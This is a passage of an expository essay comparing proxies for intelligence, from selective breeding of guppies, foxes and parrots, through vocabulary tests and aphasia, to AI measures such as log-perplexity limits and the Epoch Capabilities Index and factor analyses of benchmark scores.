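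With such drawbacks, the best learners may leave fewer offspring, which can keep a breeder's gains below what the equation predicts. The drawbacks may also help explain why flies haven't all evolved to learn fast already.

### Guppies bred for larger brains

Comparisons between species can't easily separate brain size from the other ways species differ. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues avoided this problem by breeding guppies for large or small brains relative to body length. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes the procedure. The researchers couldn't weigh a living guppy's brain, so they let pairs breed first, then killed the parents, weighed their brains and kept the offspring of the pairs with the largest and smallest relative brain sizes. They did this in three separate populations, each starting with 75 pairs.

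After two generations, the large-brained lines had brains 9 percent bigger than the small-brained ones. In the 2013 report of the experiment, large-brained females were better at learning to use the number of symbols on a card to find food. They also had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring, which fits the idea that brain tissue takes a lot of energy to maintain. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed the claim that larger brains had improved learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended it in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013).

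Later tests partly supported both sides. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning*, found that large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster. Finding a route is quite different from telling numbers apart, so this suggests that a bigger brain helps with more than one kind of learning. But Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014), in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, found that the large-brained lines also had a more proactive personality, meaning broadly that they were bolder and quicker to explore. A bolder fish may get through a maze sooner without being a better learner.

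*Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning* (2020) reports a test of 96 females from the seventh generation, in which the researchers repeatedly switched which choice earned food. The lines already differed by 15.4 percent in brain size and 11.9 percent in neuron number by the fifth generation, but brain size did not predict the females' learning strategies.

Larger brains may still have been useful outside these tests. *The quick are the dead* mentions that large-brained guppies survived better alongside predators, although *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* found this only in females. Survival also depends on traits other than learning, such as boldness and swimming ability. The experiments make it plausible that brain size affects several abilities in guppies, but the benefit varies with task and sex, so brain size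 is at best a rough proxy for a general ability.

### Foxes bred for tameness

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia, choosing parents by how calmly and fearlessly they reacted to people. Neither he nor his successors selected the foxes for problem-solving. In 2005, Brian Hare and colleagues tested kits from this line by hiding food in one of two places, then pointing and looking at the right one. The kits followed these gestures as well as dog puppies did, and better than kits from a line not bred for tameness.

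Selecting foxes for temperament also made them better at following human gestures, a correlated response in a cognitive skill. Hare's team argued that the skill was a by-product of selection against fear and aggression. Perhaps a fox that isn't afraid of people can apply social skills that foxes already use with each other. The result doesn't support a general intelligence factor, because following gestures is one narrow social skill. If the tame foxes also did better on puzzles that involved no people, that would be evidence of a broader change.

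Selecting parrots by vocabulary could have a similar effect. A calm bird that likes company spends more time listening to people and may learn more words for that reason alone. To find out whether the descendants had become cleverer or only tamer, a breeder would need to test them on problems they could solve alone, with nobody they knew in the room.

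## How well words track intelligence

People use several verbal abilities as proxies for intelligence. A breeder may pick parrots by vocabulary, a listener may take a fluent speaker for a clever one, and in November 2026 the chief scientist of OpenAI proposed tracking the intelligence of AI models by how well they predict text. These proxies involve different abilities. Tourists reading from a phrasebook can produce words without knowing what they mean. A child can know every word in an arithmetic problem and still be unable to solve it. Someone can predict the word "after" from "happily ever" without having followed the story.

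### Vocabulary tests in people

If IQ is the standard, vocabulary is one of the best single measures of intelligence in people. In 1918 Lewis Terman reported that the vocabularies of 631 schoolchildren correlated at 0.91 with their mental age on his full American version of Binet's scale. The children's different ages inflated that figure, because older children know more words and also do better at nearly everything else. In the Wechsler scales, the most widely used IQ tests, people explain increasingly difficult words, and their scores correlate at about 0.8 with full IQ. Even scores on the ten-word multiple-choice test in the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, correlate at about 0.7 with scores on a longer intelligence test.

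Part of the Wechsler correlation arises because the vocabulary score counts towards the IQ. If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, each correlates at 0.74 with the total of all ten, but at only 0.67 with the total of the other nine. Even with a correlation of 0.8, people with the same vocabulary score can differ considerably in IQ. The standard deviation of IQ among them would be 9 points, compared with 15 in the whole population.

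The psychologist Arthur Jensen argued that vocabulary tests measure intelligence well because people learn most words by inferring their meanings from context, not from definitions. A child might work out what "tepid" means, for example, on hearing that someone reheated the soup because it was tepid. A child who reasons well therefore learns more words from the same conversations. The results from Kievit and colleagues fit this account, since teenagers who were better at completing patterns at the start later gained more vocabulary.

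On this account, a vocabulary score reflects years of past learning, so it fairly compares only people who have had similar chances to learn the words. An English vocabulary test is a poor measure of how well someone who grew up speaking Vietnamese can reason. The score can also stay high after the ability that produced it has declined. Most people's vocabularies keep growing well into middle age or later, while their speed at solving unfamiliar problems falls from early adulthood. Doctors use this to estimate what a dementia patient's IQ was before the illness. In the National Adult Reading Test, which Hazel Nelson published in 1982, patients read aloud irregular words such as "ache", a skill they often keep for some time as their reasoning declines.

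### Aphasia and Williams syndrome

*Aphasia* is a loss of language after brain damage, most often from a stroke. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues reported on three men with severe aphasia who struggled with sentences in which swapping two nouns reverses the meaning, such as "the lion killed the man". The men could still do arithmetic, including sums with brackets and subtractions, where the order of the numbers matters. In 2000, Varley and Michael Siegal described a man with severe grammatical problems who could still work out the causes of events and recognise when another person would hold a false belief.

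Brain scans of healthy people support the same conclusion. Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues found that the brain regions that respond most to sentences respond little or not at all when people do arithmetic or hold information in working memory.

Results from larger groups of patients are less clear. Juliana Baldo and colleagues found that patients with worse language tended to do worse on some problem-solving tests. But a large stroke can damage neighbouring regions with different functions, so this correlation doesn't prove that the problems required language. One patient who reasons well without grammar is stronger evidence, because he shows that the task can be done without it. However, all these patients had decades of normal language before their strokes and had presumably learned arithmetic with its help. Their cases show that adults can reason without much language, but not whether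 a child could learn to reason equally well without it.

Williams syndrome seemed to show the opposite pattern. People with this rare condition lack a stretch of about 26 genes on one copy of chromosome 7, and their IQs average around 60. In a well-known case reported by the psychologist Ursula Bellugi's group, a teenager with an IQ of 49 gave a lively spoken description of an elephant, but her drawing of one was hard to recognise. Early reports described language in the syndrome as more or less intact.

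Later researchers found a smaller gap. Children with the syndrome usually start talking late, and their grammar mostly matches their general ability. Carolyn Mervis and Angela John reported in 2008 that these children knew the names of concrete things much better than words for relations of space, time or quantity. The clearest contrast is between how well they know concrete words and how very poorly they copy patterns with blocks.

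Vocabulary is a misleading proxy for intelligence in people with Williams syndrome. In the general population, a correlation of 0.8 between vocabulary and IQ means that people who score 85 on vocabulary, where 100 is average, have an average IQ of about 88. For a person with Williams syndrome and the same vocabulary score, that prediction could easily be 20 points too high. The correlation reflects how most people develop, and it can fail in someone whose brain developed differently.

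### Talking birds

According to Guinness World Records, a budgerigar named Puck could say 1,728 words when he died in 1994. Alex, an African grey parrot that the scientist Irene Pepperberg studied from 1977 until his death in 2007, used roughly a hundred. A word count would rank Puck far above Alex, but there is evidence of understanding only for Alex.

Pepperberg taught Alex by letting him watch one person ask another about an object and hand it over when the other named it correctly. In one test, she showed him two objects and asked either "What's same?" or "What's different?" He had to reply with "colour", "shape" or "matter", meaning the material. For a green wooden triangle and a blue wooden triangle, "colour" was the right answer to "What's different?" but the wrong answer to "What's same?", so a bird that ignored the question could not do well. Alex was right about three-quarters of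 the time, while guessing among the three words would succeed a third of the time. He did at least as well with objects he had never seen before.

In a later test, Alex saw a tray of blocks in groups that differed in colour and number, and heard a question such as "What colour four?" He had to understand the number word, find the right group and name its colour, and he succeeded in more than 80 percent of trials. Once, when he kept saying "five" although no group had five blocks, the experimenter asked him what colour five was. He answered "none", a word he had learned to use when objects had nothing in common or did not differ.

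The usual worry about a result like this is unconscious cueing. Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic but was watching for tiny movements by the questioner. As her main precaution, Pepperberg had someone who could not see the objects write down or repeat what Alex said. A cue would also have had to convey a particular word, which is harder than signalling when to stop tapping a hoof. The tests are good evidence that Alex understood some words and could use them to answer new questions. But they involved only one bird, taught intensively for decades, so they can't show whether parrots that know more words are generally better at solving problems.

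Surveys of pet owners can't show that either. Lauryn Benedict and colleagues collected owners' reports on hundreds of parrots in 2022 and found that African greys could say about 60 words on average. Most owners thought their birds used words in fitting situations, but an owner may remember the time a parrot said "goodnight" at bedtime and forget the times it said it at noon.

### Song and problem-solving across species

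The best evidence for a link between vocal learning and other abilities in birds comes from comparing species. In *Songbird species that display more-complex vocal learning are better problem-solvers*, Audet, Couture and Jarvis (2023) tested 214 birds from 23 species, most of them caught in the wild in New York State. They used earlier publications to score each species' *vocal learning complexity* on how many songs and calls it has, whether it can learn new sounds throughout life, and whether it mimics other species.

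After a night without food, the birds faced four problems that required removing, piercing or pulling something to reach seeds or worms. They also had to go round a transparent barrier, learn which of two colours marked food, and relearn this after the colours switched. Species with more complex vocal learning needed fewer attempts to solve the four problems, with a correlation of 0.85 among the 15 species with reasonably large samples. The more complex vocal learners also had larger brains for their body size. These links held after the researchers allowed for shyness, fear of new objects, body weight, and how closely the species were related.

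Vocal learning complexity was not related to how well the birds learned the colours, relearned them or got round the barrier. If complex song were a sign of general intelligence, it should have gone with better performance on those tasks too. Noise could have hidden some of these relationships, especially for the barrier task, which is a doubtful measure of self-control. But the study found a relationship for only one kind of problem, and a bird's success at pulling and piercing things may depend partly on how skilfully it moves. Audet and colleagues suggest that vocal learners may have enlarged brain circuits for movement next to the circuits for song.

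### Why the link may fail within a species

Within songbird species, the evidence that individuals with more elaborate song are more intelligent is mixed. Neeltje Boogert and colleagues found in 2008 that male zebra finches with more complex songs learned a new way of finding food in fewer attempts. In 2011, Boogert's group reported that song sparrows with more songs were quicker at reaching around a barrier, but no better at the other tasks in the study. Kendra Sewall and colleagues found in 2013 that song sparrows with more songs did worse on a test of spatial learning.

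Differences in upbringing could have distorted these comparisons, since a young bird that hears a poor tutor may never develop a good song. A recent zebra finch experiment reduced this problem by raising birds under controlled conditions and comparing their songs with a known model. *Variation in song structure does not predict associative learning performance* scores each male on one component that combines the length of his song, its number of elements and syllables, and how well he copied the model. This component captured 73 percent of the variation in song. Males with higher scores did no better on any of the learning tasks. The component was not quite a single measure of song quality, because the number of syllables contributed to it weakly and in the opposite direction from the other measures.

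Audet and colleagues think they found a clear link mainly because species differ much more than individuals do. Greater variation in vocal skill does produce a stronger correlation, even when its effect on problem-solving stays the same. Suppose that each extra point of vocal skill adds one point of problem-solving, and that other influences add random variation with a standard deviation of 10. If vocal skill has a standard deviation of 20 across species, the correlation is 0.89. If it has a standard deviation of only 5 within a species, the correlation is 0.45, which a study of a few dozen birds could easily miss.

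Traits that rise together across species can have the opposite relationship within a single species. Large mammal species, such as elephants, tend to live longer than small ones, such as mice, yet Great Danes die several years younger than Chihuahuas on average. Someone who bred dogs for size to make them live longer would get shorter-lived dogs, because the genes that make one dog larger than another aren't the ones that gave elephants long lives. Similarly, songbird species may have evolved varied songs and skill at extracting food together over millions of years, even if the genes that now make one canary sing better than another affect only its song. To predict whether breeding parrots for vocabulary would improve their problem-solving, a breeder would need to know the genetic correlation between the two traits in parrots, which a comparison of species can't supply.

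### Dogs that learn names

A few dogs understand a great many words, though they can't say any. John Pilley and Alliston Reid reported in 2011 that a border collie named Chaser had learned the names of 1,022 toys over three years. Pilley tested her by asking for toys that were out of his sight, so he couldn't show her where to look. Chaser also knew several commands, such as to fetch something or touch it with a paw, and could respond correctly when they were combined with the toys' names.

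Chaser was very unusual. Claudia Fugazza and colleagues found in 2021 that most dogs failed to learn the names of even two toys in three months of training. A small number of dogs, most of them border collies, learned new names quickly, and the researchers call such dogs gifted word learners. If learning names mainly reflected a dog's general intelligence, most dogs should fall somewhere in the middle. The sharp division suggests a more specific talent, or an unusual interest in toys.

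In 2022 Shany Dror and colleagues, from the same group, taught gifted and ordinary dogs to pick out a particular toy, then tested them in the light and in the dark. The gifted dogs were no better at finding it. In a comparison of border collies the same year, owners rated the gifted ones as more playful. Playful dogs may learn more names because they spend more time with toys and people, just as tame parrots might learn more words. These studies are small and cover few skills, so they only weakly suggest that a talent for names is separate from other abilities.

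### Predicting text

Vocabulary tests are nearly useless for ranking current language models, because the models know almost every word in a dictionary. In people, a large vocabulary indicates skill at inferring meanings from a few examples, but it doesn't in models, which have trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The models' training provides another measure. Developers split text into *tokens* (words or parts of words) and train a model to give a high probability to whichever token comes next.

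*Log-perplexity* is the average penalty for a model's predictions, where each penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If a model gave two successive tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the penalties are 0.11 and 2.30, and the log-perplexity is 1.20. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to the log-perplexity, or about 3.3 in this example, which is equivalent to choosing among 3.3 equally likely tokens on average. A model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0. Developers also call log-perplexity *loss*, and *pretraining loss* is the loss of a model that has learned only to predict text.

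OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants AI companies to use this as a common measure. In his November 2026 proposal, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Pachocki argues that progress in AI comes mainly from training better predictors, and that later techniques draw out abilities the predictors already have. He concludes that a measure based on perplexity could provide "a shared benchmark for general intelligence", and that companies could agree not to go below certain values until they can better understand and monitor their models.

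The table gives the values he discusses. The third column converts them, assuming natural logarithms, into the probability that a model typically gave to the right token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
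| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematics |
| Possible future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | Unknown |

Such a small improvement in prediction could separate the first ChatGPT from a model that solves famous problems partly because most tokens are easy or arbitrary and only a few require hard thinking. Suppose that one token in a hundred is the answer to a difficult problem, and a new model raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.9. That alone lowers the log-perplexity by 0.045. Raising the probability of every token by under 5 percent, for example from 0.400 to 0.418, would lower it by the same amount, and a model might do this just by learning how OpenAI's programmers lay out their code. Log-perplexity is an average, so it can't distinguish between these two kinds of improvement.

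People are also worse than even small, early language models at guessing the next token of ordinary web text, as Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022. If perplexity were used as a scale of general intelligence, it would rank those models above people. Pachocki proposes it only for comparing AI models, where this problem doesn't arise.

### What reasoning training adds

OpenAI lists four weaknesses of the measure:

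- Companies train on different data and test on different data, which makes their results hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out progress made after the first stage of training.
- The lowest achievable value is unknown, because some of what people write is unpredictable.

Of these, progress after the first stage of training is the most serious problem for a measure of intelligence. In the first stage, *pretraining*, a model only learns to predict text. Developers then use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the model for results such as correct answers. Much of this training teaches it to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. Asked for 47 × 86, a model without this step must produce 4,042 immediately. A model that reasons can first write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, and then add them. Reasoning greatly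 improves what a model can solve, but Pachocki's measure comes from the model before this training.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, notes that OpenAI's published perplexity values changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Over the same period, the longest software tasks that OpenAI's models could complete about half the time went from those that take a skilled person a few minutes to those that take several hours, an improvement that perplexity alone would not have shown. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years to reasoning and other later training.

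Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, made the same objection with more detailed figures. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and compared loss with a capability index that combines many benchmark scores. IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models.

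| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, largely because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but scores 12 points below o3. A rule against models with a log-perplexity below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

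Pachocki partly answers this by claiming only that pretraining creates abilities which later training draws out. On this view, GPT-4o's base model already had much of the potential that o3 displayed. That could make perplexity useful for forecasting, and Kaplan agrees that loss can help predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a system's potential is different from its current abilities, and nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at 0.91 or 0.76. Mowshowitz also doubts how much the link between perplexity and mathematics proves, since nearly everything about AI models has improved over time.

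Using the measure as a limit could weaken it further. Kaplan warns of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies facing a limit on pretraining would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, which would make their models more capable at the same perplexity. Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including benchmark scores from fully trained models and direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring.

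### Comparing companies

With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are comparable because both companies used the same data and the same *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens.

Two models that predict text equally well can get different scores if they use different tokenizers. Suppose both give a 12-letter word the same overall probability, with a total penalty of 2.4. If one model's tokenizer splits the word into two tokens and the other's splits it into three, their average penalties per token are 1.2 and 0.8. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested dividing the total penalty by the length of the text in bytes, which would give both models the same score. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that this problem affects OpenAI's own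 series, because GPT-4o used a different tokenizer from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the published values may not allow for the change.

The choice of text also matters. Pachocki notes that skill at predicting code is a poor guide to the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models trained on. An English vocabulary test is a poor guide to a Vietnamese speaker's abilities for a similar reason. Even with a common tokenizer, companies would have to agree on which texts to include and how much weight to give each, just as anyone combining scores from word puzzles and mazes has to choose the weights.

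### The sudden fall in 2026

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the values. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation for the acceleration, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and only in smaller part to AI doing the research. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz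 thinks this unlikely, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little test data.

Capability indexes don't show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested on 5 December that this may be because models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer, which perplexity doesn't measure. If so, overall ability could have risen steadily, mainly through better reasoning up to 2025 and through better prediction in 2026.

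Even without that discrepancy, the figures wouldn't mean that intelligence was growing seven times as fast. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a LessWrong-style analysis of AI measures, compares prediction accuracy to reaction time and vocabulary size in people, which don't change in equal steps with intelligence either. Equal steps are especially hard to define because the lowest possible log-perplexity is unknown. If it is 0.60 on OpenAI's code, going from 0.99 to 0.91 removes about a fifth of the avoidable error, and so does going from 0.80 to 0.76, a drop half as large. If it is 0.30, the same two steps remove about 12 percent and 8 percent.

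## Correlations between AI benchmark scores

Log-perplexity does not measure what a model gains after it has learned to predict text. *Benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI models, test the finished model. One benchmark contains graduate-level science questions, another contains repair tasks for real software, and a third contains questions about videos. A model that beats its predecessor on one benchmark usually beats it on most others. This resembles the positive manifold in people, so researchers have analysed benchmark scores with the methods that psychologists developed for intelligence tests.

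### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Averaging benchmark scores would be misleading, because most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks. Each benchmark also distinguishes between models only within a limited range of capability. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. Most newer models would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an easier test of understanding sentences.

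Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with both problems by adapting *item response theory*, a family of models that estimate test-takers' ability and test difficulty together from the scores. The research group Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new models appear. The central formula is

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

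where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The *logistic function*, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent.

Inverting the function converts a model's score into its distance from the benchmark's difficulty. If the slope is 1, a model that scores 88 percent is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2 units, above that difficulty. A model that scores 27 percent is about 1 unit below it, because ln(0.27/0.73) is about −1. The two models are therefore about 3 units apart. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, the same scores would put them about 1.5 units apart.

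The formula can also compare models that have never been tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. In this invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 1 and the easy one has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% | not tested | −1 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | not tested | 88% | 5 |

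The middle model has a capability of 2, and its score of 27 percent on the hard benchmark means that its capability is 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty, which is therefore 3. The new model's capability is 2 units above that difficulty, at 5. The formula also gives estimates for the scores missing from the table, which are about 2 percent for the old model on the hard benchmark and about 99 percent for the new model on the easy one.

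Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They estimated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope by finding the values that together came closest to reproducing those scores. In 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

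The scale's zero and unit size are arbitrary. For example, adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so these values don't mean that GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable. A model's value can also shift slightly when new data come in, even if its own benchmark scores haven't changed.

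Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Epoch AI has also placed people on the index, using their scores on some of the same benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues checked the index against METR's *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The index accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. A single benchmark of science questions accounted for 75 percent, and the median for 18 individual benchmarks was 62 percent. Cronbach and Meehl wanted this kind of outside evidence for a psychological test. However, METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clear right answers, so they are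 fairly similar to many of the benchmarks in the index.

### Evidence for one main dimension

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, as they must for the index to be a good summary. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models they share and found a median correlation of 0.73. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlated almost as strongly (0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

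Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind the index. The first component captured about half the variance, and its largest weights were all positive and similar in size. Epoch AI had to fill in missing scores using the five most similar models. This may make the data look somewhat more orderly than they are, because a model that is unusually weak on a benchmark it was never tested on gets a typical score for it.

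The largest study used many more models but fewer kinds of test. For *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac collected scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They started with 3,862 models but kept 591, because many were slight variations on one another. The correlations between the 12 tests were all positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance.

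In people, the average correlation is usually between 0.45 and 0.50. The gap is partly due to the AI tests being more reliable. Many contain hundreds or thousands of questions, and models don't get tired or lose concentration. If human tests have a reliability of about 0.8, perfectly reliable versions would correlate at about 0.6.

The tests were also more alike than those in a human battery. Nine of the 12 came from a single benchmark, MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. Three sets of knowledge questions, on topics such as ethics and health, correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, so they were nearly the same test. None of the tests measured spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac point out that even the verbal tests in human batteries correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, but those tests are still more varied than questions drawn mostly from one benchmark.

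A general factor alone also didn't fit the 12 tests well. Ilić and Gignac had to add a narrower factor for knowledge and reading, and allow for extra similarity within three pairs of tests. The general factor was still by far the strongest.

### Evidence for more than one dimension

Epoch AI's second component was much smaller than the first, and it was borderline whether it was larger than chance would produce. It gave positive weights to benchmarks of computer use and long tasks, and negative weights to benchmarks of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on the component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

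Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their formula's errors. Recent Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a software repair benchmark, and several did worse on one that involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A single number can therefore predict most scores fairly well but not reflect differences that matter when choosing a model for a particular job.

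Those differences can change the order at the top. Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. According to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, these were the scores when GPT-6 Astra came out:

| Index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics, which means it did as well on mathematics benchmarks as a model with an overall score of 170 should. Someone who cares mostly about software would rank Fable 5.1 first. The gaps are also small compared with the likely errors. For example, an earlier estimate for Gemini 3 Pro was 154, with a confidence interval from about 152 to 158.

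*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models have three abilities rather than one. It analyses the scores of 29 models, the newest from early 2023, on 27 tasks. Three factors, reflecting reasoning, comprehension and the prediction of text, accounted for 82 percent of the variance. The statistical model fitted poorly, partly because there were so few language models, but a second method better suited to small samples produced a similar grouping.

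The three-factor result from Burnell and colleagues conflicts with the other studies less than it seems to. The 27 tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, so a first principal component would capture at least 57 percent of the variance. Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors, which in the chimpanzee studies could make a general component disappear from the same data. The three factors also correlated with one another, at between 0.22 and 0.51.

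The factors respond differently to training. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better (a correlation of 0.44 with the reasoning factor) but predict text worse (−0.50). If everything depended on one ability, training shouldn't raise one factor and lower another. This difference may also explain why OpenAI measures log-perplexity before training models to follow instructions.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

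Krakauer examined whether the general factor in AI models has changed over time. He used four older benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming, and analysed the models released in each period separately.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of variance in first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
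| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models. Krakauer suggests that they split one general ability into two, with reasoning models better at problems that need a long search and other models better at recalling knowledge. This is plausible, because a long chain of reasoning helps more with a hard proof than with remembering the capital of Mongolia.

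The evidence for a second factor is very thin, however, and Krakauer warns that four models are too few to confirm one. Four models with unrelated scores on four benchmarks would typically produce a first component explaining about 60 percent of the variance by chance, so a figure of 64 percent is almost no help in judging how strong the general factor was in that period. By then the best models were also close to full marks on some of these benchmarks, and when all the models score between 90 and 95 percent, small chance differences can decide their ranking. When Krakauer combined all the periods, the first component stayed above 90 percent throughout.

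Krakauer also looks for specialisation by removing the first component and examining what remains. On five benchmarks, the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. Removing a component that weights five benchmarks almost equally leaves each model with five remainders that add up to roughly zero, so their correlations have to average about −0.25. The average is therefore not evidence of a trade-off between abilities. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, which fits the idea that models differ in more than overall ability.

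### Why AI models are not a natural population

Psychologists usually test people who grew up at about the same time and were not designed to do well on the tests. AI models differ in both respects, which affects what the correlations between their scores mean.

Newer models score higher on almost every benchmark, so comparing models from 2019 with models from 2025 will produce a high correlation between almost any two benchmarks, even if they have nothing else in common. Epoch AI warns that this affects its own figures. METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 onwards and so correlate highly with other measures, while one of the reading benchmarks covers only models released since December 2024, whose ranking is less predictable.

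Krakauer estimated how much of the general factor comes from progress over time by comparing each model's scores with those expected for its release date. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, this adjustment lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71 and the share of variance explained by the first component from 90 to 77 percent. Progress therefore accounts for some of the general factor but far from all of it.

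Models released in the same month still differ in size, and developers usually release large and small versions together. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor in benchmark scores is largely a proxy for the number of *parameters*, the values a model learns in training. Similarly, the leading component in Shalizi's analysis of cars was roughly the size of the car.

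Kearns proposes a statistical model in which an AI system's size affects a few separate capabilities, which in turn affect its benchmark scores, with some measurement error. This model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis after accounting for complexity, and the dominant general factor disappeared. The model also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis better than a rival method that estimates capabilities from principal components of the scores and ignores measurement error.

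These results show that researchers can describe the data without a general factor, but they don't rule out a general ability in models. Making a model larger might improve one shared ability that raises every score. Size also leaves much of the variation in the general factor unexplained. The two correlated at only 0.54 among Ilić and Gignac's models, and size mattered much less above about 10 billion parameters.

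Most developers also train their models on overlapping collections of text from the internet, so scores on two skills may correlate because models learn both from the same websites. Finally, developers try to raise their scores on the benchmarks their customers look at. Epoch AI accepts that its index will overestimate models whose developers have concentrated on the benchmarks, and it sees signs that developers of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, do this more.

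### Deep or contingent generality

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one. They do so because customers want models that can write, code and solve mathematics problems.

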